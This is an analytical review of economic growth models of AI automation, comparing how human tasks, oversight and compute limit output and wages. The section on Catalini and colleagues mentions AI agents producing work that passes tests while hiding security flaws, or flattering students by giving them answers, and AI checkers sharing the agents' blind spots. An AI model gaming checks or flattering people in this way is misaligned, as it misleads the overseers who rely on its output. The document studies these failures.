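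σ also affects whether growth explodes at all when people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the flywheel by a number, Φ. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. It is approximately

Φ = (0.5 + x/(1 − σ))/3

where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year, 0.5 is people's own rate of improvement, and 3 is the economy's total growth rate in percent, including population. With σ at 0.3, Φ is about 1 at the historical x of 1.7 and about 2 at the computer industry's x of 4. (The full model gives 0.95 and 2.06.) If σ were 0.5, as some of the estimates suggest, Φ would be 1.3 at the historical pace, and growth would eventually explode without any break from the past. It would probably still take more than a century.

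A low σ means that the economy needs all its tasks, but machines could still do every one of them. Evidence for a low σ therefore suggests that a lasting human role would limit output, but it gives no reason to expect the role to last.

### Objections from people who expect faster growth

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) accepts the model as a way of measuring past automation but doubts that it captures AI. One of his objections is that, in the model, each new idea improves machines at every task by the same proportion. In practice, as the remaining human tasks become more expensive, companies have strong reasons to focus on automating them. If research directors were the last weak link and earned enormous salaries, AI companies would try very hard to build a machine that could direct research.

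The objection is strong against the assumption that 3% of tasks stay with people forever. If machines have no ability at a task, multiplying that ability by a general improvement still gives zero, but research aimed at the task might give them some ability to start with. The objection is weaker against the forecast for the next few decades, because the historical pace already includes whatever inventors have achieved since 1950 by aiming at particular tasks. They have always had reasons to aim at expensive labor, and Jones and Tonetti assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labor costs first.

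Coey also suggests adding digital workers, an AI workforce that grows through investment and can do tasks alongside people and ordinary machines. In the model's equations, machines are perfect substitutes for people within a task, so digital workers make a difference only if they can do tasks that other machines can't, or if their numbers or abilities grow faster. Both are plausible for cognitive work. But without robots, people still have to do the physical tasks, and with σ at 0.3 that limits output to the 3.2 times calculated above. Digital workers can therefore take over nearly all of the directing and checking without causing explosive growth.

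Coey's point that people often use AI as a partner in a task matters more for oversight. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine does each task, so a better computer doesn't make a worker better at a task they still do. Suppose instead that the last human task is checking AI's work, and that every ten years better tools double the amount one person can check. Output could then grow by about 7% a year indefinitely, even though people never gave up the task. The model's low figure of 0.5% follows from assuming both that people keep the last tasks and that tools never help with them.

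The main dispute is whether the past is a good guide. Coey argues that the last three to five years brought important new information about AI, and that AI may change how research works by helping scientists combine earlier results and choose better experiments. Jones and Tonetti partly answer this objection with the computer-industry simulation, which they regard as one of two extremes. That simulation still follows a past pattern, though, and Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, more than twice the simulation's rate.

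Bayesian Investor argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they had learned from one task to another. On this view, the slow decline in human tasks since 1950 reflects the use of single-purpose machines, each of which took over one task. General-purpose robots would arrive around 2030 and do the tasks that growth still requires people to do. σ would then matter little, since machines could do every scarce task.

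The point about general learning is serious. An economy that automates 2% of its remaining tasks each year has to build or adapt a machine for each one, and a machine that learns most tasks could replace that whole process. The argument is weaker when it moves from software to physical work. Bayesian Investor relies on benchmarks where AI completes longer and longer cognitive tasks, and simply claims that the trend extends to robots. Jones cites self-driving cars, which engineers have been working on for more than twenty years since a 2005 race organized by DARPA, the US military's research agency. That record suggests caution about dates, although cars also show that machines can eventually learn a difficult physical task.

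The dispute with Bayesian Investor is mainly about when capable robots will arrive. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts more broadly disagree about AI's economic effects mostly because they have different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differ on how fast AI will progress. Weak links are an obvious point of disagreement, since two people can expect the same AI in 2035 and still differ enormously about output if only one of them thinks the economy will be short of something other than AI.

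That scarce input doesn't have to be human. Bayesian Investor expects energy to limit growth once robots can do people's work, and Conversable Economist points out that AI won't create more land or natural resources. Jones and Tonetti's model has only labor and capital, and the economy can always build more capital. Incomes become infinite in the model because it leaves out every other scarce input. If it included land or energy, growth could slow down even if machines did all the work and oversight.

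## A model in which human checking limits growth

Jones and Tonetti leave people mostly care and manual work, whereas Catalini and colleagues make checking AI's output the scarce task that limits economic growth. They expect AI to make work cheap to produce far faster than people can check whether it is good. Their equations include this assumption explicitly, so we can trace which of their conclusions depend on it.

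### Two costs and four kinds of work

The model compares two costs for every kind of task. The cost to automate is what a firm pays for an AI agent to do the task. It falls as compute and recorded knowledge grow, and firms use an agent once it costs less than a person's wage, w. The cost to check is

c = w × t/S

where t is the time until the truth about the work comes out and S is the checkers' experience. Some coding errors show up in milliseconds, when a program fails to compile, while a venture capital fund may wait years to learn whether an investment was good. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome. Firms pay for checking only if it costs less than a budget, B, the most they will spend to make the task safe.

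These two comparisons sort all work into four zones. (The names are from the paper, but the examples are invented.)

| Zone | Can an agent do it for less than the wage? | Can people afford to check it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Building a web page |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Writing a ten-year investment plan |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Rewiring a house |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Restoring trust between feuding departments |

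Suppose agents can cheaply do 70% of tasks and people can afford to check 50%. Catalini and colleagues call the difference, 20 points, the measurability gap. The runaway risk zone can be larger than this gap, because people can afford to check some tasks that agents can't do cheaply. If only 40% of tasks are both cheap for agents to do and affordable for people to check, the zone contains 30% of all tasks. As compute grows, agents can cheaply do more tasks, but nothing in the model automatically makes checking cheaper.

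The formula counts the whole wait as a cost, however little of it the checker spends working. If an expert earns $200,000 a year, S is 10, and an investment plan takes five years to show results, checking the plan costs $100,000, even if the expert can read it in an afternoon. Catalini and colleagues justify this by pointing out that someone remains responsible for the plan until the result comes in. But being responsible for a plan may take hardly any time, so the formula makes slow results look like a shortage of human time.

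### What unchecked work does to the economy

Output in the model comes from capital, knowledge and effective labor, which combines two inputs:

L = N^(1 − α) × M^α

N is people's work on whatever machines can't yet measure, including directing and checking AI. M is execution, which people and agents both supply. Agents' work counts toward M only to the extent that people can check it, and the model calls this fraction the verifiable share, s. The rest adds nothing to output and can also use up wealth. The loss is

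X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × (number of agents)

where τ, alignment, measures from 0 to 1 how closely agents pursue what people intended. With 1,000 agents, s at 30% and τ at 0.9, the loss is 70 units, which the economy can neither consume nor invest. Catalini and colleagues have in mind work that looks fine at first, such as software that passes every test but contains a hidden security flaw, or an AI tutor that pleases students by giving them the answers. Firms use such agents anyway because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the damage. If this goes far enough, the result is what the paper calls a "Hollow Economy", with a great deal of activity and little of real use.

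The equations make the strong assumption that unchecked work adds nothing. Even a perfectly aligned agent produces nothing unless people can afford to check its work. Suppose an agent gets 95% of its tasks right, a correct task is worth $10, and a mistake does $50 of damage. An unchecked task is then worth $7 on average. That average falls to zero if a mistake does $190 of damage, and becomes a loss of about $40 if a mistake does $1,000 of damage. The assumption therefore suits a hospital or a power grid much better than a firm that writes product descriptions.

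### Five years of doubling

Suppose agents do 100 tasks in the first year and people check all of them. The agents' work then doubles every year, while people can still check only 100 tasks a year. The last column shows the same calculation with tools that let each person check ten times as many tasks.

| Years of doubling | Tasks done | Share checked without tools | Share checked with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
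| 0 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 200 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 400 | 25% | 100% |
| 3 | 800 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 6.3% | 63% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 3.1% | 31% |

The tools help a lot, but they postpone the decline by only a little over three years. To keep the share at 100%, they would have to double each person's checking capacity every year. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the paper, describes the time a person needs to check AI's work as "fixed by biology". Biology limits how many hours a person can work in a day, but the number of tasks they can check in an hour depends on tools, which the paper itself recommends investing in.

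Checking only a small share of the tasks is also less alarming if people choose them at random. If a random 100 of the 3,200 tasks contain no mistakes, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. The same would hold if the agents had done three million tasks. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to sample this way. Sampling is good at detecting common mistakes but can easily miss a rare one that could ruin the firm.

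The example matches an extension that the paper only sketches, in which the volume of work grows faster than people can check it and the verifiable share falls toward zero. In the core model, that share counts kinds of tasks, so the number of agents doesn't affect it. If people can afford to check code, the model counts all code as checked, even when a million agents are writing it.

The core model therefore has no ceiling on output. It combines human input and execution with σ at 1, so when α is 0.5, each thousandfold increase in checked execution raises effective labor about 32 times. The paper says that even if AI did 99% of execution, the last 1% of essential human oversight would prevent runaway growth. That could follow if σ were below 1, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, but under this paper's formula, with a 1% weight on human input, a thousandfold increase in execution raises effective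 labor 933 times. The limit comes from tying the volume of checked work to human hours, which the core equations don't do.

Even with that limit, the economy would keep growing as long as knowledge did, much like an ordinary economy with a fixed workforce. But the model also assumes that people do the research, and the paper is much less explicit about this than about human checking. The equation for new knowledge includes human research time but no agents, although according to the introduction, agents are expected to form hypotheses and design experiments.

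### Fewer juniors, and experts who train their replacements

Catalini and colleagues think that human oversight tends to undermine itself. One reason is what they call the "Missing Junior Loop". People become good at checking by first doing routine work, and AI is taking over that work. In the simplified model, experience settles at

S = (routine work + practice)/d

where the two activities are shares of people's time and d is the rate at which experience fades. If people spend 40% of their time on routine work and none on practice, and d is 10% a year, S is 4. If automation cuts routine work to 10% of their time, S eventually falls to 1 and checking costs four times as much. Spending 30% of their time on simulated practice would prevent the loss.

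This happens slowly, however. After five years S would still be about 2.8, which would raise the cost of checking by about 40%, while the work to be checked, doubling every year, would grow 32-fold. The equation also assumes that people learn nothing from checking. A junior programmer who spends every day looking for mistakes in an AI's code, and later finds out which ones they missed, would presumably learn something, which would make the loss of experience smaller.

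The paper also suggests that experts' pay may rise faster than their experience, which would make the most experienced checkers the most expensive per task. If so, losing experience would make checking cheaper, so this argument and the one about juniors can't both apply to the same tasks.

The other reason is the "Codifier's Curse". A doctor who overrules an AI or a lawyer who corrects an AI's contract produces training data for the next one. Lawyers as a group might do better to withhold their corrections, but each one gains by selling them before a competitor does. In the equations, this data lowers only the cost of execution. But a correction records a mistake someone found, which is what an AI would need to learn checking. Catalini and colleagues accept this elsewhere, listing "specialist validators" among the first workers AI will displace. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that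 checking will stay scarce because of human biology.

### The evidence on young workers

As direct evidence of the missing junior loop, the paper cites a payroll study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends that study to June 2026, using records from the payroll company ADP. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The earlier 16% came from a different method, and by the newer measure the gap was 15% in July 2025. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more, and experienced workers show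 no comparable gap.

How much of this AI caused is uncertain. Before adjustments, young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers with college degrees in each occupation halves the difference to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that education may be the channel through which AI acts, since AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education could hide a real effect. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

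Iscenko and Millet (2026) object that almost half of the fall among young software engineers and customer-service workers had happened by June 2023, when ChatGPT was only seven months old. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports a New York Fed analysis that attributes the decline more to remote work than to AI, because new graduates are harder to train at a distance. Remote work probably explains part of the decline, but the difference is still 15 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for remote work alone.

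Even if AI caused the entire drop in junior hiring that the study found, this would confirm only the first step of the argument. The study doesn't measure anyone's ability to check work, and a shortage of experts would take many years to appear.

### Whether AI can check AI

If checking is so expensive, firms will try to have AI do it. In the paper, the cost of AI checking falls in proportion to compute, so it eventually drops below any budget and the measurability gap closes. Catalini and colleagues call this an illusion, arguing that an AI checker trained on similar data to the agent has similar blind spots and will tend to accept the agent's mistakes.

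Suppose agents do 10,000 tasks and make 500 mistakes, and each AI checker catches 90% of those mistakes. The table compares checkers that err independently with checkers that all miss the same 5% of mistakes.

| AI checkers per task | Mistakes left if errors are independent | Mistakes left with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 5 | 26 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 25 |

A firm with one AI checker can't tell whether additional checkers would share its blind spot. If they do, adding more soon stops helping, and a firm that expected to have almost no mistakes left would have 25. This part of the argument is convincing. But AI checking still removes 95% of the mistakes, so it does harm only if the firm becomes overconfident and drops better checks or takes on riskier work.

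The paper builds the harm in with a penalty. In the simplified model, alignment settles at

τ = T/(T + η × gap)

where T is the share of human time spent on oversight and η measures how quickly unsupervised agents drift from what people want. With T at 10%, η at 1 and a gap of 0.4, alignment is 0.2. If AI does the checking, the paper multiplies η by a number "much greater than 1". At 10, alignment would fall to 0.02. But AI checking also closes the gap, and when the gap is zero, alignment is 1 however large the penalty is. Catalini and colleagues presumably mean that the gap closes only on paper while the true gap remains. Their equations don't separate the two, so the model assumes the danger of AI checking instead of deriving it.

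The replacement test asks what happens if machine checking is cheap and its errors are independent.

| Result | If only people can check | If machines can check cheaply and independently |
|---|---|---|
| Measurability gap | Widens | Closes |
| Checked share of agents' work | Falls toward zero as volume grows | Approaches 100% |
| Loss from unchecked work | Grows | Approaches zero |
| Loss of junior training | Makes checking more expensive | Hardly affects the cost of checking |
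| Pay for checking | Rises with scarcity | Can't exceed the cost of the compute |

People would still earn an income, because the formula for effective labor makes it essential that they do other unmeasured work, such as choosing goals. If capital receives a third of national income and α is 0.5, that work earns another third forever. This result depends on assuming that σ is 1 and that agents contribute nothing to N. Restrepo instead assumes that compute can do everything growth requires.

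Slow results would also remain a problem. The paper's formula for AI checking leaves out t, the delay before results are known, but a machine would have to wait to see how a ten-year investment turns out, or guess, just as a person does.

Much therefore depends on how independent machine checkers can be of the AI they check. A program that checks mathematical proofs line by line follows fixed rules and has learned nothing from the AI that wrote the proof. Catalini and colleagues agree that such work is safe to automate. But their model counts any check that a test or program can do as execution, so checking stays human by definition, however little of it is left. The same is true of judgment in the early definition by Agrawal and colleagues. Only experiments with real reviewers can show how far AI checkers share the blind spots of the AI they check.

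Catalini and colleagues don't calibrate the model. They don't estimate the penalty or the rate at which experience fades, and they take the growth of compute, the wage and the checking budget as given. The model can therefore suggest directions of change but not dates, and the paper's statement that AI will transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months doesn't come from the model. Clark, in *Import AI 447*, a newsletter on AI research, suspected that the economic theory was there more for show than to support the argument. That criticism seems too harsh for the four zones, which usefully separate what agents can do from what anyone can afford to check, but it is fair for the claims that growth has a ceiling and that AI checking must backfire.

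### Paying people to stay alert

Catalini and colleagues assume that an expert who spends an hour checking does an hour of careful work. Knowledge at Wharton describes a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which people check carefully only if they benefit from it, and their attention becomes more expensive as AI becomes more reliable.

Suppose a careful check takes $1 worth of a reviewer's effort and catches any mistake. The firm can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus whenever the finished work is correct. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything loses the bonus on one task in ten, and a bonus of $10 is just enough to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus has to be $100. The firm pays it on every task, since the work is always correct after a careful check. The table assumes a mistake costs the firm $500.

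| AI's error rate | Average loss per task without checking | Reviewer's effort | Bonus needed per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 | $1 | $10 |
| 1% | $5 | $1 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $0.50 | $1 | $1,000 |

At an error rate of 1%, a check that takes $1 of effort would save $5, but the firm would have to pay $100 to get it. The firm will probably give up on checking, and Bastani and Cachon show that it might even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps reviewers alert. At 0.1%, the check isn't worth even the $1, so the firm loses nothing when people stop checking. The problem is worst when AI is good but its mistakes are still expensive enough to justify checking.

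Some evidence supports the behavior the model assumes. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends employing people who know which tasks the AI does badly so they can concentrate on those, but this helps only if the AI's mistakes are predictable.

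Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the problem affects every payment scheme that rewards only accuracy and can't fine the reviewer. As the AI's error rate approaches zero, the payment needed to keep people checking grows without limit. Their solution is for the firm to plant mistakes secretly. If it inserts errors into 5% of tasks and pays $20 for each one a reviewer corrects, careful checking earns an average of $1 per task, however reliable the AI is. That is enough to cover the reviewer's effort, and when the AI's error rate is 1%, it costs the firm $1 per task instead of $100. The planted mistakes have to resemble the AI's real ones, or reviewers will learn to look only for the planted kind. This is hard for a firm that doesn't know what its AI gets wrong.

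## Models in which AI needs no human guidance

Firms wouldn't have to keep human reviewers alert if AI could review work as well as people can. Restrepo models an economy in which AI can do this and all other work without human guidance, and he lists decision making among the work it will take over. People in his model still earn wages, and many may keep their jobs, but wages shrink toward zero as a share of national income.

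### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, which has to expand for output to keep growing, and supplementary work, which can stay fixed while output grows forever. If bottleneck work doesn't expand, the value of one more unit of it rises without limit, while one more unit of supplementary work never becomes extremely valuable. As illustrations only, he suggests that producing energy, feeding people, science, policing and decision making are bottlenecks, and that crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and judicial work are supplementary.

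In Restrepo's model, firms eventually automate all bottleneck work as compute grows, because scarce human decisions would otherwise become worth more than the compute needed to make them. Restrepo argues that comparative advantage would not lead AI to specialize in other work and leave these decisions to people, because a fixed supply of human decisions can't keep pace with an endlessly growing supply of everything else. People may still make some decisions, but those decisions no longer limit growth.

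Supplementary work can stay entirely human, but only while people do it for less than the cost of the compute needed to replace them. A human judge in this economy keeps the job because that compute has more valuable uses.

### Why people's work adds to output instead of multiplying it

Suppose output is the square root of the product of execution and deciding, which makes σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, equal to 1. Each unit of compute does one unit of execution, and 100 people each do one unit of deciding. With Q units of compute, output is √(100 × Q). People always receive half of output, so a hundredfold increase in compute raises their pay tenfold.

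Now suppose that 50 units of compute can decide as much as one person. Each person who decides frees 50 units of compute for something else, so the economy in effect has Q + 5,000 units to divide between the two tasks. Once Q is above 5,000, the best division gives

Y = (Q + 5,000)/14.1

One more person now adds 50/14.1, or about 3.5, to output, whether the economy has ten thousand units of compute or ten billion. Competition sets the wage at this amount. The wage stays above zero because replacing a person would take scarce compute away from other uses, but it no longer grows with the supply of compute. With 500,000 units of compute, people earn 3.5 each, or 1% of all income in total, compared with 35 each and half of all income if AI could not make decisions.

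Restrepo proves that, in the long run, output takes the form

Y = A × (Q + H)

where A is the output from one unit of compute and H is the compute that it would take to replace everyone's work. This holds for any production function that meets some technical conditions and in which doubling labor and compute doubles output. (Supplementary work that stays human adds a separate amount, which can't exceed what the compute to replace it would produce.)

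The path to the final wage depends on whether AI is limited by compute or by its inability to decide. If AI can decide from the start but compute is scarce, pay in the example rises with compute until it reaches 3.5, then levels off. If compute is already plentiful when AI becomes able to decide, pay drops suddenly. With 20,000 units of compute, it would fall from 7.1 to 3.5 per person.

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before any AI existed. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce as before. In the example, if people could also do one unit of execution each, 100 people without machines would make 0.5 each, far less than 3.5. But Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt in *Discussion*, their comment on Restrepo's paper, that this result helps today's workers, who already benefit from partial automation.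 People whose pay fell from 7.1 to 3.5 would take little comfort in still being better off than they would be without machines. The proof also assumes that labor and compute are the only scarce inputs. People in a zone without AI would need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

### How small labor's share could become

Labor's share of income can't exceed H/(Q + H). Restrepo estimates this limit by measuring people's work by the computing power of their brains, citing estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for each person. At the lower figure, the brains of 8 billion people together perform 8 × 10^25 operations a second.

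| Total compute, in operations a second | Highest possible labor share |
|---|---|
| 10^21 (Restrepo's figure for today) | 99.999% |
| 10^26 | 44% |
| 10^28 | 0.8% |
| 10^54 | less than one part in 10^28 |

The last figure for compute is an estimate of what might be possible in the very long run. By Restrepo's numbers, the world's computing capacity has grown about tenfold every six years since 2007. At that pace it would reach 10^26 operations a second in about 30 years. But if a brain performs 10^18 operations a second, the limit at that capacity is still 99%, so the calculation is of little use for predicting the next few decades.

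It also rests on several premises. AI must be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and firms must already have automated all the bottlenecks. Compute must keep growing without limit, no other input can be scarce, and markets must pay workers and compute what they add to output. The numbers also depend on the assumption that replacing a person takes as much computation as a brain performs, although an AI might need much more or less. If it needed a thousand times as much, the limit on labor's share would be 99.9% at 10^26, but still practically zero at 10^54. The efficiency of AI therefore affects only the timing of the collapse in labor's share.

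Thompson and colleagues question the premise that compute will keep growing. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips, and between 2014 and 2023 they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. But algorithms have theoretical limits too. If compute stopped growing at 10^24, labor could keep nearly all income even if AI could do everything.

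### Whether human tasks have a maximum complexity

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. It divides work into much smaller tasks than a job description does. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of defining the desired output, writing a prompt, reading the result, evaluating it and deciding whether to try again. People did all of these things long before generative AI existed. On this view, overseeing AI is a new combination of old tasks, and an AI that had mastered the old tasks could do the new job as soon as it appeared. This is a strong argument against the hope that new tasks will keep people employed, provided that combining the small tasks isn't itself a difficult skill.

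In the model, machines can do every task below a certain complexity, and that threshold rises exponentially. Machines eventually become able to do all human tasks if the brain limits how complex those tasks can be; otherwise, some tasks always remain for people. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) identifies the range of tasks as the main difference between the model's four scenarios.

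| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year, forever | Grow about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many disappear quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then grow again from about year 9 |

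Output grows by about 2% a year under business as usual and eventually by 18% a year in the two AGI scenarios. Korinek and Suh took the timelines for those two scenarios, 5 and 20 years, from a 2023 forecast by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. A wage collapse means that a worker earns no more than a unit of capital that does the same work.

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse before AI can do everything because displaced workers crowd into the tasks that remain. If the economy has ten units of capital for every worker, labor loses its scarcity value once machines can do 10/11, or 91%, of tasks. The other 9% still require people, but there are more than enough workers to do them. So even if only humans could ever check AI's work, checking would pay badly if everyone could do it and there wasn't enough of it to go around. Korinek and Suh assume that all workers are equally able to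 do any remaining task, which is unrealistic for expert checking. When they let skills differ, a shrinking group of top workers can earn more and more while everyone else's pay collapses.

New capital can rescue wages by making labor scarce again, so it matters how fast automation proceeds. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages grow by 2% a year in the long run if firms automate 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and by 18% if they automate 9%. Beyond that, faster automation hurts workers. At 15%, wages grow by only 6%, and above 18% they stagnate. (At 15%, output grows three times as fast as wages, so labor's share approaches zero. The paper's proposition gives one, which its own growth rates rule out.)

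This protection for wages also depends on capital being able to grow without limit. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed input, such as minerals, that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. After 25 years, workers have lost their advantage over capital, although there are still tasks that only people can do.

### Full automation in GATE

Korinek and Suh take AI progress as given, but in *GATE* (2025), a model by the research group Epoch AI, progress depends on investment. Spending on chips and research increases the compute available for training, and AI trained with more compute can do a larger share of tasks. AI can do every task once training compute reaches an amount that the user of the model chooses. Compute not used for training runs "digital workers", each of which does as much of a task as one person. The economist Ben Golub points out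 in a review of the model that this turns labor into something an economy can accumulate.

GATE's default σ is about 0.6. The table shows the maximum possible output with unlimited digital workers and a fixed amount of ordinary capital, compared with an economy where people do everything.

| Share of tasks that AI can do | If displaced workers stay idle | If they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
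| 50% | 2 times | 3.1 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 45 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 2,000 times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

If people kept 1% of tasks forever, such as the final approval of AI's work, the economy could become at least a hundred times richer before those tasks limited its growth. With Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3, the 100 would fall to 3.6 and the 2,000 to 72. Whether a little human oversight matters for growth depends heavily on σ, and Korinek and colleagues note that estimates of it range from below 1 to above 1.

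In GATE's default scenario, world output grows by 23% in 2027, a figure the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* noted with some disbelief. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* adds uncertain investors, companies that ignore the wider benefits of their research, and workers who can't change tasks, all of which slow growth. Growth is then 12% a year when AI does 40% of tasks, but it is still explosive near full automation. The default model also puts 20% of world output into AI development immediately, which Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* calls unrealistic. The general pattern deserves more trust than the dates, and Epoch AI gives users much the same advice.

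### Physical work

In GATE, AI without a body is a perfect substitute for labor in every task, though Epoch AI acknowledges that much of the work would require robots. Restrepo, who counts energy as part of compute, assumes that computers can control whatever machines they need. Both assumptions are much more plausible for checking code than for physical work such as repairing a roof.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025) changes this part of Restrepo's model. Moravec's paradox is that machines need far more computation for movement and perception, which people find easy, than for logic and mathematics. If some essential physical work cannot be automated and has a fixed weight in a production function with σ at 1, labor keeps that share of income forever, for example half if the weight is one half. Labor's share still falls to zero eventually if the work can be automated but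 takes a very large amount of compute, unless compute stops growing.

In Bara's numerical example, physical work takes ten million times as much compute as cognitive work, and AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. These dates aren't reliable, because the example treats an estimate of the world's computing power per second as a yearly total and counts the hours of only about half a million full-time workers. If the yearly total is corrected and the workforce is set at 3.6 billion, there is already enough compute for the cognitive work, and there is enough for the physical work after about 50 years.

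The permanent labor share requires a physical task that no amount of compute can do. Bara suggests that limits on energy or reaction time might make some tasks impossible to automate. But human bodies already do these tasks on very little energy, so a long delay in automating them seems much more plausible than a permanent barrier.

Even a delay would change who gains. The 2026 scenarios by Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because they leave out advances in robotics. In the most extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, output grows by 15% a year, and labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Workers in cognitive occupations earn 11.5% less than they would without AI, while other workers earn 34% more. The lasting human jobs in such an economy needn't involve overseeing AI. For example, an AI could tell an electrician which wires to connect and inspect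 the result through a camera.

### Preferences and ownership

Some work may stay human because people want it to. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement fans pay to see. They argue that Restrepo's results on growth would still hold, since output can grow without limit as long as AI can do enough of the other work. His result on labor's share of income is less certain to hold, because his production function goes directly from work to what people value, and he assumes that people want the same mix of things however rich they become. But as people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on healthcare, education and entertainment. If very rich people spent most of their money on human performers and teachers, labor could keep a substantial share of income. Some people might also want to work for its own sake.

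Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people "nostalgic", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. Judges and lawmakers are responsible for much of a society's direction and accountability, so reserving their jobs for people is the most direct way for human oversight to survive in these models. Enough nostalgic jobs would keep wages growing even when AI could do everything. But if a government reserved enough of them to make wages grow as fast as possible, the economy would eventually give up almost all of its potential output. Korinek and Suh also doubt that the preference for people in these jobs would last. If AI judges were clearly fairer than human ones, it might become hard to defend leaving cases to people.

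All these models also assume that machines produce exactly what people value without human direction. In GATE, which has no wages or markets, a "benevolent social planner" assigns every worker and every unit of compute to maximize people's consumption over time. In Restrepo's model, competitive markets send compute to its most valuable use. In both models, a unit of AI work counts for as much as a unit of human work, which rules out the hidden losses that Catalini and colleagues expect from delegating to AI.

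In a market economy, customers help direct production through what they buy, so their influence over it depends on their income. If labor's share of income fell to 1%, people who lived on wages alone would direct about 1% of production, and the owners of compute would direct the rest. The owners wouldn't have to supervise anything, since their income would come from owning the compute.

Restrepo suggests redistributing this income to everyone, or treating compute as a public resource like land. In the earlier example with 500,000 units of compute, a 1% tax on the income from compute would be enough to double what workers receive. The owners would lose little, but they would have to accept the tax. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners' wealth could give them overwhelming political power, and that workers might then not receive even the wages that competitive markets guarantee them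 in the model.

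## Models in which AI does the research

Most models of full automation take improvements in AI as given. But AI companies use AI in their own research, so better AI can speed up the research that produces still better AI. How much it speeds up research depends partly on who chooses the experiments. An AI that can run a thousand experiments a day learns little if they are badly chosen, and it can run only one a day if a person needs a day to choose each one.

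### The idea production function

Growth economists describe research with an idea production function, which gives the rate at which a technology improves from the research effort and the ideas people have already found. A simple version is

growth rate of A = R/A^β

where A is the level of the technology, R is research effort, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, R has to double every time A doubles just to keep A growing at the same rate. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows down.

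When AI does the research, R rises with A. If A is the efficiency of AI software, doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Let m be the number of times R doubles when A doubles once. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(β − m) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if m is greater than β. Suppose m is 1 and the first doubling takes a year. If β is 1.25, the second takes 1.19 years, so progress slows. If β is 0.8, the second takes 0.87 years and the third 0.76, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years.

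Now suppose people still direct the research, their work has a weight of 10% in R, and their number doesn't grow. If σ is 1, m falls from 1 to 0.9. With β at 0.8, progress still accelerates, but the infinitely many doublings take 15 years in total. If σ is 0.5, R can't rise above ten times its starting level, so progress eventually slows again as ideas become harder to find. Human direction therefore prevents runaway progress in this example only if σ is below 1.

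Forecasters use the term "research taste" for a skill that includes setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Few growth models separate this skill from the rest of research, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists "research taste and vision" among the things economists have yet to model.

### Feedback through other research and the wider economy

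*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. The model also includes an economic loop, like Jones and Tonetti's flywheel, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

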